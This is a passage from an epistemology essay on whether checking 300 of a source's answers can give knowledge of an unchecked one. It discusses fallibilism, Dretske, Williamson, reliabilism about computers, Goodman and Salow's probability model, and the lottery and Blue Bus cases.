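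Likewise, the verifier's information can leave open both that answer 301 is wrong and that she knows it is correct. She can then grant that it might be wrong without having to conclude that she doesn't know it. But she can't claim that she does know it either, so she has to leave the matter undecided. In *Fallibilism and Consequence*, Marushak also objects that Worsnip's data establish possibly false knowledge only if the logic of "might" is classical. He concludes that fallibilism can't be straightforwardly proved or refuted from how people use such words.

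The way people talk about certainty is just as inconclusive, and it would be rash to base a theory of knowledge on it. Turri (2011), in *Mythology of the Factive*, suspects that many philosophers came to think knowledge requires certainty because they confused "knows" with "knows for certain". He finds nothing wrong with saying that someone knows something but doesn't know it for certain. But Marushak cites Stanley's observation that it sounds wrong to claim to know that Bill came to the party and then add that this is not certain.

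### Dretske's requirement on signals

The American philosopher Fred Dretske reached a demand for probability 1 from a theory of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it as follows:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F, given r and what the receiver already knows, is 1, but is less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows.

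Dretske holds that knowledge is belief caused by information. A fuel gauge gives a driver the information that there is petrol left only if the probability of this, given the reading, is 1.

He has several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a source could carry the information that answer 301 is correct and the information that answer 302 is correct, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that both are, because the probability of that could be about 0.83. Information would also be lost as people passed it on. If the source's answer gives the truth a probability of 0.91, and the verifier's report gives the source's answer a probability of 0.91, a colleague who hears only the report might fall below the threshold, although each step met it. Finally, any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white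 ones, nobody can know just from the contents of the bag that the ball is red.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that real instruments never meet this standard. Physicists expect any particle counter to miss some particles and register some that aren't there, and it would be absurd to say that their experiments convey no information. He was also untroubled by the loss along a chain, since information does decay when people copy it. This is a good defence of partial information, but it does not show that partial information is enough for knowledge. Suppes himself held that an attendant who consults a boiler's pressure gauge can know at most what the gauge reads, not what the pressure is.

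The bag of balls example shows only that a probability of 0.94 is not enough for knowledge when the sole link between the evidence and the colour is a proportion. It leaves open whether a probability below 1 can be enough when the link is of another kind, such as a source's ability to answer the question.

Dretske's demand is milder than it sounds. A voltmeter's spring could break, or a prankster could interfere with the wiring, but Dretske gives these possibilities a probability of 0. He treats their absence as part of a fixed background, which he calls channel conditions. Otherwise, he says, nothing would ever communicate anything, much as no refrigerator would ever be empty if every molecule in it counted as a thing. He admits that what one may hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

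The verifier's figure of 301/302 is therefore different from Dretske's probability. She infers her figure from her checks, but his probability depends on how reliably the answer varies with the facts, whether or not she knows how reliable that is. Dretske developed his account for perceptual knowledge. If we extend it to a source's answers, she can know answer 301 provided that, under the actual conditions, the source would not have given it unless it was true. A possible error counts against her only if it is relevant, but Dretske's example of a relevant error sets a strict standard. If the boy coming through the door could be Jimmy's twin, Johnny, one can't know by looking that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny hardly ever comes home so early.

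### Williamson and the probability of what one knows

Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson in the example about Cheesewright's cough) also holds, but for a different reason, that whatever a person knows has probability 1 on her evidence. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he identifies a person's total evidence with all the truths she knows. The probability of p on her evidence is then the probability of p given everything she knows, which is trivially 1 if she knows p.

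This may seem to make testing useless, because the 300 checks give answer 301 a probability of about 99.67 per cent, and more checks would bring it closer to 100 without reaching it. Jeffrey Dunn similarly argued that if the evidence gives a conclusion a probability of only 0.9, it is mysterious how that probability could later rise to 1 without further evidence.

In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson answers by separating three stages. Before the checks, the verifier knows neither how they will turn out nor whether answer 301 is correct. Just after them, she knows the results, and the probability that the answer is correct is high but below 1. She then accepts the answer outright. If the circumstances are favourable, she thereby comes to know it, it becomes part of her evidence, and its probability becomes 1. The checks are still useful because they lead her to accept the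 answer and give her good reason to do so. One can also gain new evidence without receiving anything from outside at that moment. Williamson imagines seeing a woman who looks vaguely familiar and realising, some minutes after leaving, that she was John's sister.

Williamson applies the same pattern to sampling. A person who draws balls from an urn often enough, putting each one back, can sometimes come to know that all the balls are red. If the urn holds ten balls and one of them is white, the chance of missing it in 100 draws is about 1 in 38,000. Williamson thinks the person can know despite this chance, provided that conditions are favourable and she hasn't, for example, been picking up the same ball every time. Similarly, people who see white smoke rising from the Sistine Chapel can learn that the cardinals have elected a pope, but not if a disaffected Swiss Guard lit the fire while he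 thought the voting was still going on. They would not know it then even if the election had just finished.

On this view, the second premise of the infallibilist's argument about the 700 unchecked answers is false. If the verifier accepts one of the 996 answers and so comes to know it, her evidence now includes that answer. If she accepts one of the three false ones, her evidence includes only the results of her checks. She can't tell which situation she is in, but Williamson accepts that people often can't tell what their evidence includes. For example, someone at a zoo who mistakes a cleverly painted mule for a zebra wrongly thinks his evidence includes having seen a zebra.

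Williamson's position is consistent, but it doesn't show that the verifier knows answer 301. Anything she knows has probability 1 automatically, so we can't use that probability to find out whether she knows the answer. Whether she does depends on which circumstances are favourable, and his examples illustrate this without giving a general test. A critic may also feel that when evidence guarantees p only because it includes p, it doesn't give the kind of guarantee infallibilists wanted.

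### What strict infallibilism costs

Some infallibilists hold that knowledge requires certainty as well as truth. In *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, Climenhaga argues that a person knows only what is certain for her, where certainty depends on her epistemic position and not on how sure she feels. Climenhaga argues that this explains many plausible claims about knowledge, including that people in Gettier's cases lack it and that someone who knows that p can rationally act as if p and stop inquiring whether p.

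The claim about inquiry is a problem for fallibilists. If the verifier knows that answer 301 is correct, she seems to have no reason to look it up. But if the answer is the dose of a dangerous drug, she obviously should, because a 1 in 302 chance of killing the patient is far too high. An infallibilist can say that she should check because she doesn't know. A fallibilist has to say either that she loses her knowledge when the stakes rise or that people can know something and still have good reason to check it. Stoutenburg points out that Brown's view implies something like the second option. This counts against the view, though many people would accept the implication, since a surgeon who knows which leg to operate on still rereads the chart.

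Infallibilism has more serious drawbacks. Norton argues that no amount of inductive evidence guarantees a claim about the world. Someone who sees that the clock in the town square reads noon can check it against a clock in a shop window, but the same faulty system may control both. If knowledge requires certainty, people don't know even the best-supported results of science, or what they have learned from newspapers, teachers and doctors. Norton responds by dropping the truth requirement, which few others are willing to do.

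Strict infallibilism requires ruling out every possibility of error, so the verifier would not know the 300 answers she checked any more than the one she didn't. She looked them up in reference books that could contain misprints or worked them out by methods that could have gone wrong, and she now relies on memory or notes that could also be mistaken.

Some infallibilists would accept scepticism. Dodd (2011), in *Against Fallibilism*, doubts that infallibilism leads to scepticism but would accept the view even if it did, because he thinks it explains more than fallibilism does. Kyriacou (2023), in *How Not to Be a Fallibilist*, attacks the assumption that people know a great deal, on which the sceptical objection to infallibilism depends. He traces the assumption to mental shortcuts and biases, and argues that fallibilists who rely on it reason in a circle. If he is right, sceptical consequences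 don't refute infallibilism. But the infallibilists' own objection still isn't specific to tested sources, since it applies equally to an untested source and to an encyclopedia that everyone trusts.

The verifier isn't certain of the 300 answers she checked or of answer 301, so her lack of certainty can't explain why she would know the checked answers but not answer 301. Anyone who holds that view needs some other difference between looking an answer up and inferring from the source's record that it is correct.

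## The case that a tested source gives knowledge when it is right

Philosophers who think that the verifier can know answer 301 can deny any such difference. When she looks an answer up in a reference book, she relies on a source that has usually been right before. She does the same when she believes answer 301. If the book gives her knowledge when it is right, so does the source she has tested.

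### Grounds for believing a witness

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that people's only reason to believe testimony is that they have found witnesses' reports usually agree with the facts. He said that someone whose experience of a witness is mixed should weigh the failures against the successes and be less confident accordingly.

Those who follow Hume here are called reductionists, because they reduce the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, these reasons do not ultimately rest on other testimony, and the hearer has no outstanding reason to think the speaker is wrong.

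Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tend to tell the truth. It is hard to see how anyone could collect it without circular reasoning, since one might have to check Alice's reports against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's. Local reductionists want evidence about a particular speaker on a particular kind of subject. If a friend often says he has a new puppy, one can go to his house each time and look.

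The 300 checks are evidence of this local kind. Local reductionism is often criticised for demanding evidence that many hearers don't have. A three-year-old hasn't tested her parents, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel hasn't tested the stranger, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. This criticism doesn't apply to the verifier, who has tested the source. Even non-reductionists, who think that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to, don't object to someone testing first.

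She has to be careful about how she checks. If she compared the source's answers with an encyclopedia, she was trusting the people who wrote it, and a strict reductionist will ask what grounds she has for trusting them. This worry doesn't arise for answers she worked out or observed for herself.

Reductionism is also a view about justification, and even a fraud who got lucky could give a hearer good reasons to believe him. Some philosophers therefore hold a hybrid view, which requires the speaker to actually be reliable but accepts weaker reasons from the hearer than reductionism does.

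### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argues that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the believer reached it in a reliable way. In one example, a student called Humperdink takes lessons in pseudo-logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Fraud tells him that any statement joining at least 40 alternatives with "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes such a statement for that reason, without noticing that one of the alternatives is "I exist". His belief cannot be false, but it isn't justified, because he reached it by a worthless rule.

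So a guarantee of truth isn't enough to justify a belief, and reliabilists don't think it's necessary either. Goldman leaves open whether someone with a justified belief must know that it is justified or be able to defend it.

It is natural to count the verifier's tests as part of the reliable process. Otherwise the tests may seem pointless, because someone who believed the same source without testing it would seem to be using the same process. Suppose that half the available sources answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and the other half are wrong once in 1,000 answers. A person who believes whichever source she comes across will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If she believes only sources that have passed 300 checks, she will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because the coin-tossers almost never pass.

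Someone who believes a good source without testing it is using a reliable method if we describe it as believing a good source, but an unreliable one if we describe it as believing an untested source. Both descriptions are accurate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and the definition of reliabilism alone doesn't solve it. It matters less for the verifier, whose method is reliable under either description.

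### Reliabilism about computers

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. They were responding to what Paul Humphreys had called epistemic opacity, the problem that nobody can follow all the steps of a large computation that bear on whether its result is right. According to their computational reliabilism, a person's belief in a result is justified if a reliable computational process produced the result, even if she can't follow the steps.

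Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also want her to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. They list four places to find them:

1. verification and validation methods
2. robustness analysis, which examines whether results hold up when conditions change
3. the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
4. expert knowledge

The 300 checks supply only part of this.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think the theory needs two amendments. First, Durán and Formanek speak of the computation as reliable, but a belief also depends on the person reading the output. Their example is a rescue robot that labels what it sees, for instance "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable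 process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Second, Schmidt and Blatt think the degree of reliability required depends on the moral stakes. An error rate that is acceptable in a quiz may be too high for a police officer using the robot to search a suspected bomb laboratory.

Both amendments affect the verifier. Her checks measure how often the source's answers are right, so they support her belief only if she reads answer 301 as carefully as she read the 300 she checked. If Schmidt and Blatt are right about stakes, whether she has tested enough also depends on what she wants the answer for.

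### Same checks, different knowledge

Suppose two verifiers, Ada and Bea, check the same 300 answers together and find no errors. Ada then believes answer 301, which is true, and Bea believes answer 302, which is false. They have been equally careful, and their confidence and evidence are equally strong. Bea does not know that answer 302 is correct, because knowledge requires truth. On the affirmative view, Ada does know that answer 301 is correct.

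Whether someone knows something doesn't depend only on how well they tried, so Ada can know and Bea not know even though only luck separates them. This can seem unfair to Bea, but we can still credit her with doing everything right by calling her belief justified or reasonable, as most epistemologists would.

How much someone learns from a reading commonly depends on how accurate it is. Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, describe Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. He doesn't learn his exact weight, only that it lies within some interval around 175.4. Because he can't learn anything false, that interval must include his actual weight. So if the scale is very inaccurate, he learns less from the same reading than he would have from an accurate scale.

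Bjorn may not have known at first how good the scale is. Goodman and Salow say he could have learned this by repeatedly weighing objects of standard weight, which is a track-record test. If the scale passes, he can know that it isn't too unreliable, and then the mere possibility that it is terrible doesn't stop him from learning roughly what he weighs.

Two people with the same evidence can differ in more than whether their beliefs are true. Bacon (2018), in *Inductive Knowledge*, compares two worlds in which every emerald is green. In one world this is a law of nature. In the other, emeralds are blue or green at random and all happen to be green. In both worlds, someone who has seen 100 green emeralds correctly believes that the next one will be green. But in the random world it could easily have been blue, so Bacon thinks that only the observer in the lawful world can know. Similarly, a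 third verifier, Cara, might have a source that tossed a coin for every answer and got all 301 right. Cara would lack knowledge too, but factivity can't explain why, as it does for Bea, because Cara's source was right.

### Knowing that one knows

Ada may be able to know that she knows answer 301, even though her notes would look the same if she had been in Bea's position. Her reason for thinking that the answer is correct is also a reason for thinking that she knows it, but it supports this less well because "I know it" is a stronger claim than "it is correct".

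Suppose that Ada knows a true answer only if the source's error rate is below 1 per cent, and that she began with Laplace's uniform prior over that rate. After 300 checks find no errors, answer 301 has a 99.67 per cent probability of being correct. The probability that both the answer is correct and the error rate is below 1 per cent is only about 95 per cent. If knowing something requires a probability of at least 99 per cent, she can know that answer 301 is correct without being able to know that she knows it.

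She would then be a counterexample to the KK principle, that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. Philosophers disagree about the principle, and Goodman and Salow show that some versions of their account support it and others don't. The affirmative view doesn't need the principle, and most reliabilists lose nothing by rejecting it.

Many philosophers think that people should assert only what they know. By this rule, Ada may tell a colleague that answer 301 is correct, but Bea should not have said the same of answer 302. "I know that answer 301 is correct" is also an assertion, so Ada may say it only if she knows that she knows. Otherwise, she may say that the answer is correct but not that she knows it is.

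Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, reject the rule. They point out that we don't normally criticise a speaker who had good reason for what she said, even if it turns out to be false. A rule to assert only what one believes with justification would fit our practice better. Under that rule Ada and Bea may both speak. A defender of the stricter rule could answer that Bea has broken it but has an excellent excuse, so our reluctance to blame her doesn't settle whether the rule is correct.

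### Knowing things that had a small chance of being false

None of this helps Ada if even a small chance of error rules out knowledge. *Knowing Against the Odds* (Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, 2014) argues that it doesn't, using the example of a row of 1,000 fair coins. Someone will flip them in order and stop at the first that lands heads. In fact the second coin will land heads.

It seems that you can know in advance that he will never reach coin 1,000, since 999 fair coins would first have to land tails. You don't know that he won't flip coin 1, because he will. So there is an earliest coin that you know he won't reach. You also know that the coin just before it won't land tails, because if it did, he would go on to the next. Yet that coin is fair and, for all you know, he will flip it.

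That sounds wrong, and the easiest way to avoid it is to deny that you know he won't reach coin 1,000. Dorr and colleagues think this denial would rule out far too much other knowledge. A leaf on a maple that loses all its leaves every winter will very probably stay on the tree in any given hour, but surely you know it will be gone by February. The same argument applies to the leaf hour by hour, so anyone who denies knowledge about the coins must also deny most ordinary knowledge of the future.

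Rothschild and Spectre, in *At the threshold of knowledge*, support the same conclusion from the view that you know something only if your evidence makes it rational to be confident enough of it. Suppose the threshold is 99.5 per cent. The flipper reaches the eighth coin only if the first seven land tails, so the probability that he won't reach it is about 99.2 per cent, which is below the threshold. The probability that the eighth coin won't land tails is about 99.6 per cent, which is above it. On these figures, it isn't so strange that you can know the coin won't land tails without knowing that he won't reach it.

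Dorr and colleagues don't think truth and a known high chance are always enough for knowledge, though. Suppose the first 999 coins land tails, so the flipper gets to coin 1,000, and it lands heads. It was true beforehand that coin 1,000 wouldn't land tails, and this was extremely likely. But it is hard to believe that anyone knew it then. They suggest that if an outcome differs from the actual one in only one flip, then for all you know it will happen.

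To keep this verdict, they reject the KK principle. Suppose you knew that you knew a coin wouldn't land tails, and also knew that nobody can know this about a fair coin that will be flipped. You could then work out that the flipper wouldn't reach it. Goodman and Salow (2017) develop this argument in *Taking a chance on KK* and consider how a defender of the principle might respond.

The coin example only partly supports Ada. The 1 in 302 chance that answer 301 is wrong doesn't by itself prevent her from knowing that it's right. But if the source tossed a coin for that one answer, her position looks uncomfortably like that of someone who believed, just before coin 1,000 landed heads, that it wouldn't land tails.

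Bacon asks how the observations can give knowledge at all. He finds a conflict between three plausible claims:

- Before looking, nobody is in a position to know that the emeralds won't all be green by chance.
- Seeing green emeralds can't rule out that they are green by chance, since that possibility fits everything one sees.
- After enough green emeralds, one can know that they are green by law.

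The same puzzle arises for the 300 checks if we replace the law with a skilled source and chance with a lucky guesser. Anyone who thinks the checks can give knowledge has to reject one of the first two claims. They can say that Ada knew before testing that a guesser wouldn't get 300 answers right in a row. Or they can say that Ada didn't know this beforehand, but that the checks somehow taught her something beyond the fact that each of the 300 answers was correct.

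Both options are awkward. It is strange to know in advance how a coin-tosser's luck will turn out, though Bacon allows that nobody could know it in the rare case where the luck does hold. He also describes how a bookmaker could make money from someone who takes the other option. The bookmaker sells her, for $2, a bet that pays a fortune if the emeralds she sees are all green by chance. She can't yet rule this out, so she buys the bet. If she sees a blue emerald, she has lost $2. If she sees only green ones, she then "knows" the bet is worthless and sells it back for $1. She loses money either way, as the bookmaker could have predicted.

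### A model of the 300 checks

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, give a precise account of what someone in the verifier's position knows. The account uses only her evidence, the probabilities on that evidence, a threshold t and a question. It includes a question because they think people know things only relative to a question that the context supplies.

The model works as follows. Each possibility gets a likeliness, which is the probability of the answer to the question that is true in that possibility. It also gets a typicality, written τ, which is the total probability of all the possibilities that are no likelier than it is. A possibility w is then sufficiently more normal than a possibility v if

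1 − τ(v)/τ(w) ≥ t.

On the simpler version of the account, people know they are not in any possibility sufficiently less normal than their actual situation. The actual situation is never less normal than itself, so nobody can know anything false.

Suppose that the threshold t is 0.99 and the verifier starts with Laplace's uniform prior. After 300 clean checks, answer 301 has a probability of 301/302 of being correct and 1/302 of being wrong. The typicality of "correct" is 1, because neither possibility is likelier than it, and the typicality of "wrong" is 1/302. If the answer is correct, the verifier knows that it is, because the difference between the two typicalities, 1 − 1/302, is about 0.997, which is above the threshold. If the answer is wrong, she can't rule that out in the model, and she merely believes that it is correct. Ada and Bea differ in this way. With a threshold of 0.999,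 the verifier would need 998 clean checks.

This is almost too easy. Goodman and Salow acknowledge in a note that, relative to a question of the form "Is p true?", knowing that p takes only truth and a high enough probability. They add that anyone worried by Gettier's cases may want to deny that contexts ever supply such questions. Other questions give her much less, even if the source made no mistakes at all:

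| Question | What she knows about the 9,700 unchecked answers |
|---|---|
| Is answer 301 correct? | That answer 301 is correct |
| How many are wrong? | That at most 149 are wrong |
| Which ones are wrong? | That at most 149 are wrong, but not that any particular one is right |

She does better if she starts with different expectations. Goodman and Salow discuss someone who draws a coin from a bag containing one fair coin and one with two heads, flips it 100 times and sees only heads. On their account, he can then know that it is the two-headed coin. If the question was exactly how the flips would turn out, he couldn't rule out beforehand that the coin was fair and would land heads every time. If the question was only whether the coin was fair and how many heads there would be, he could rule that out from the start. So the choice between Bacon's two options may depend on the question.

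A verifier could be in a similar position. Suppose she is sure that the source either has the ability to answer every yes-or-no question correctly or answers by tossing a coin, and she gives each a probability of one half. A coin-tosser would pass all 300 checks about once in 2 × 10^90 attempts. If the source passes them all, she can know that it has the ability, and so that all 9,700 unchecked answers are correct, even when the question is which ones, if any, are wrong.

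But there could also be a third kind of source, which is wrong at random once in 1,000 answers. It would pass the test about 74 per cent of the time, so if she starts by giving each kind a probability of one third, a clean run still leaves a 43 per cent chance that her source is of this kind. She then no longer knows of any unchecked answer that it is correct when the question is which answers are wrong. She still knows that answer 301 is correct when the question is only whether it is, because the probability is about 99.96 per cent.

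So whether the verifier knows depends heavily on the question, and Goodman and Salow don't say what determines the question. They call this an urgent problem for further research. Until someone solves it, their model shows how she could know that answer 301 is right, but not that she does.

### A thousand answers at once

The affirmative view faces a problem when she believes many answers. Suppose the source has a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong on each question, independently of the others, and she believes 1,000 unchecked answers. Suppose also that they all happen to be true and she knows each one. It seems she could combine them and come to know that all 1,000 are correct. But on her evidence, the probability that they were all correct was 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent, and it is hard to accept that she knows something so improbable.

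If she uses Laplace's rule instead of a fixed error rate, the probability that the next 1,000 answers are all correct rises to 301/1,301, or about 23 per cent, which is still far too low. It rises because, if the first few hundred of those answers are right, the source is probably better than she had assumed.

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg raised the underlying problem for rational belief in 1961. In a large fair lottery, it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win. Together, these beliefs contradict each other. Kyburg concluded that someone can rationally accept each of many claims without being entitled to accept all of them together.

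Hill and Schechter say the same about knowledge. They reject multi-premise closure, the principle that if someone knows several things, competently deduces a conclusion from them and believes it for that reason, while still knowing the premises, then she knows the conclusion. They reject it because risks add up, which was one of Dretske's reasons for demanding a probability of 1. They imagine someone who joins everything she knows into one enormous claim. Since she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, it would be arrogant of her to believe the claim, and if it were true, that would be "a happy accident". Deduction from a single premise doesn't add risk in this way, so they don't see this problem as a threat to single-premise closure.

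This seems to me the natural thing to say about the verifier, though "natural" is not proof.

Someone can know each number she looks up in a good telephone directory without knowing that the directory contains no misprints. A drawback of this view is that the verifier can't freely combine what she knows. If the 1,000 answers are sums of money, she may know each one without knowing the total. Hill and Schechter also accept that they need to explain why closure seems so obvious.

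Goodman and Salow keep closure, but only relative to a single question. The verifier may know that answer 301 is correct relative to the question of whether it is, and likewise for each other answer. But there may be no single question relative to which she knows that all 1,000 are correct. They illustrate this with ten people who each flip a fair coin until it lands heads. With a threshold of 0.95, we know that there will be between 2 and 18 tails in total if the question is how many there will be, but only that there will be between 1 and 70 tails if the question is how long the flipping will last. The drawback is that a colleague can make the verifier's claim to know that answer 301 is correct false by asking which of the 1,000 answers are wrong, although her evidence hasn't changed.

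One can also keep closure without restriction and accept that she sometimes knows very improbable conjunctions. This fits Williamson's view that a claim has a probability of 1 for her once she knows it. Bacon also accepts closure, with some qualifications, but his treatment of random cases makes it less useful to her. In the random emerald world, he holds that for all one knows, up to some fixed number of emeralds could differ from their actual colours. His earlier paper *Giving your knowledge half a chance* contains a surprising result about 1,000 independent coin flips. Given what you know, the probability that a coin will land tails is almost 1 if it will in fact land tails, and almost 0 if it won't.

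If the source's errors are random in the same way, then for all the verifier knows, a few of the unchecked answers are wrong and any of them could be, so she would not know even answer 301. Someone who keeps unrestricted closure and follows Bacon can therefore say that she knows only if the source has no random errors left to make. For a source that is wrong 0.3 per cent of the time, the affirmative view is easier to defend without multi-premise closure.

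### Whether past success is enough

Duede (2022) raises a different objection, from the philosophy of science, in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*. Duede argues that past success alone cannot justify scientists in believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Such a model is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. The record of deep learning in general doesn't justify the belief, because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A particular model can do very well on a large random test, but Duede thinks this isn't enough either, for three reasons.

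Training often produces many models that do equally well on the test but behave very differently in use. Real data also often have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than in a normal distribution, and the test may have missed many of them. Finally, the models are opaque, so scientists can't look inside to find out which of the equally successful models they have or where it will fail. Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on these models, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to work out.

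His argument is strongest for questions the model hasn't answered yet. Answer 301 was already in the batch when the verifier drew her random sample, so it doesn't matter to her how the model would behave on next year's questions. Any extreme cases in the batch were as likely to be drawn as the ordinary ones, but she still can't tell how bad the remaining errors are.

For new questions, a defender of computational reliabilism can agree with Duede and concede that 300 checks are not enough by themselves, since past success is only one of the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek list. Another kind, robustness analysis, could distinguish two models that did equally well on the original test if they respond differently to altered questions.

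A reliabilist like Goldman can make a bolder reply to Duede, who asks what justifies people in believing that a model is reliable. On Goldman's view, the verifier's belief in answer 301 can be justified because the process is reliable, even if she isn't justified in believing that it is. But Durán and Formanek can't use this reply, because they require her to have reasons. It probably won't satisfy the verifier either, since she ran the tests to get a reason to believe the source.

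## The case that high probability is not enough

The verifier's tests give her a good reason to believe answer 301, but that may not be enough for knowledge. A lottery ticket holder also has a good reason to believe that his ticket has lost, yet most philosophers think he doesn't know that it has. If they are right, the verifier may lack knowledge too.

### The ticket and the newspaper

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two people with losing lottery tickets. The first person's ticket had one chance in a million of winning. The draw is over, but he hasn't heard the result and believes from the odds alone that he lost. The second person's ticket had one chance in a thousand. She looks up the winning numbers in the newspaper, and hers aren't there. Suppose that if she had won, there would have been one chance in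 a thousand that the paper printed the wrong numbers. The probability that she won is then about 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, the same as his.

It seems that she knows she has lost and he doesn't. The argument from these verdicts is short:

1. The ticket holder has a true belief with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, but he doesn't know that he has lost.
2. The newspaper reader has a true belief with the same probability, and she does know that she has lost.
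3. So something other than probability makes the difference between them.

If knowledge required a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent, the newspaper reader wouldn't have knowledge either, and people would know hardly anything they read or hear. Knowledge may still require a high probability as well as something else.

Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, puts the contrast more strongly, claiming that a newspaper reader can know that she has lost even if misprints are likelier than wins. A reader with a one-in-a-million ticket, however, has both the odds and the newspaper as evidence. If the newspaper misses a winner one time in a thousand, the chance that she has won falls to one in a billion. If she instead holds a raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred, the chance that she has won after reading the same newspaper is about one in 100,000. Her belief that she has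 lost is then less probable than that of a lottery ticket holder who relies only on the odds, since her chance of having won is ten times his, yet she still seems to know.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, supports the verdict on the ticket holder with another example. If someone tore up your lottery ticket because the odds against it were so long, you would be appalled, and you would complain that they didn't know it had lost. This example is less well controlled, because someone who read the results in the newspaper before tearing it up would have had that evidence as well as the odds, and so would have run a much smaller risk of destroying a winner. The smaller risk alone could explain why you would forgive them.

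Few philosophers reject the verdict on the newspaper reader, since they would then have to deny too much other knowledge. A minority reject the verdict on the ticket holder, and experimenters have tested whether non-philosophers accept that verdict.

### Buses and gatecrashers

Courts seem to make a similar distinction. In Enoch and colleagues' main example, a bus causes harm and the question is whether it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one version, an eyewitness says it did. She is about 70 per cent reliable, so about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. In the other version, there is no witness, but everyone agrees that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts will usually hold the company liable on the witness's word but not on its market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

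A higher probability doesn't remove the reluctance. If a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten of them bought tickets, the chance that John, who was there, got in without paying is 99 per cent. Convicting him on that basis alone still seems wrong.

These cases are weaker evidence about knowledge than the lottery is. A witness who is wrong 30 per cent of the time hardly gives a court knowledge either. Courts may also have practical reasons for their rule, and Enoch and colleagues think these are its justification. If a court would convict John on the attendance figures whether or not he paid, the law gives him no reason to pay. They also argue that courts shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. If you were choosing a legal system for your children to live under, you would surely prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people to one whose verdicts are less accurate but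 more often amount to knowledge.

They argue that the Blue Bus case bears on knowledge because people show the same reluctance about the lottery ticket, where there is no court and nobody's conduct to influence. That is reasonable, but it means that the bus and stadium cases add little to the argument about knowledge unless one already accepts the verdict on the ticket.

### Sensitivity, safety and normic support

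Philosophers have offered three main explanations of what the ticket holder's belief lacks. The first is sensitivity:

*A belief that p is sensitive if and only if, had p been false, the believer would most probably not have believed that p.*

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a condition of this sort central to his theory of knowledge in 1981. If the ticket had won, the odds would have been just as long and its holder would still have believed he had lost, so his belief is insensitive. If the newspaper reader had won, the paper would most probably have printed her numbers and she would have believed she had won. Enoch and colleagues include "most probably" because a misprint, though unlikely, might be no more far-fetched than a correct report.

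The second explanation is safety:

*A belief that p is safe if and only if it could not easily have been false, given the way in which the believer formed it.*

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have all defended versions of this condition. They usually explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Close worlds are those that differ little from the actual one, and a belief is safe if it is true in the close worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Pritchard says that the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. So a win is a close possibility, however improbable. A respected newspaper takes care with lottery results, so more would have to change for it to print the wrong ones.

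Sensitivity and safety are easy to confuse. Sensitivity requires that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it, while safety requires that if the person believed the claim, it would be true. Enoch and Spectre point out in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law* that a false belief fails both conditions, so neither needs a separate requirement of truth.

The third explanation, normic support, comes from Martin Smith, one of the authors of *Lottery judgments*:

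*Evidence E normically supports p if and only if it would be less normal, in the sense of calling for more explanation, for E to be true and p false than for both to be true.*

On Smith's account, a raffle player who reads in the newspaper that she has lost is justified in believing it outright, while the holder of a one-in-a-million ticket who goes only by the odds is not. This holds even though the newspaper reader's belief may be less probable. If the newspaper printed the wrong numbers, there would have to be an explanation, such as a typing error, whereas a winning ticket would need none. Smith offers this as an account of justification, not of knowledge.

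### Is answer 301 like the ticket or the newspaper?

Suppose question 301 is whether a certain compound dissolves in water, and the source correctly answers that it does. If the source is good at chemistry, it would most probably have answered "no" had the compound been insoluble, and the verifier would have believed that instead. Her belief that the compound dissolves is therefore sensitive, like the newspaper reader's. A belief that a lottery ticket lost is not sensitive if it is based only on the odds, because the odds would have been the same had the ticket won.

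The source's ability makes her belief sensitive, and the 300 checks are only her reason for thinking that it has this ability. If the source answered question 301 by tossing a coin, it would be equally likely to answer "yes" whether or not the compound was soluble. Her belief would then be insensitive, even though her records would be the same.

The important question is whether what she relies on would have been different if the claim had been false. The Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same whoever had caused the accident. It doesn't matter much that she may describe her evidence as a statistic, "nearly all of this source's answers are right", since a newspaper reader could equally well cite the rate of misprints.

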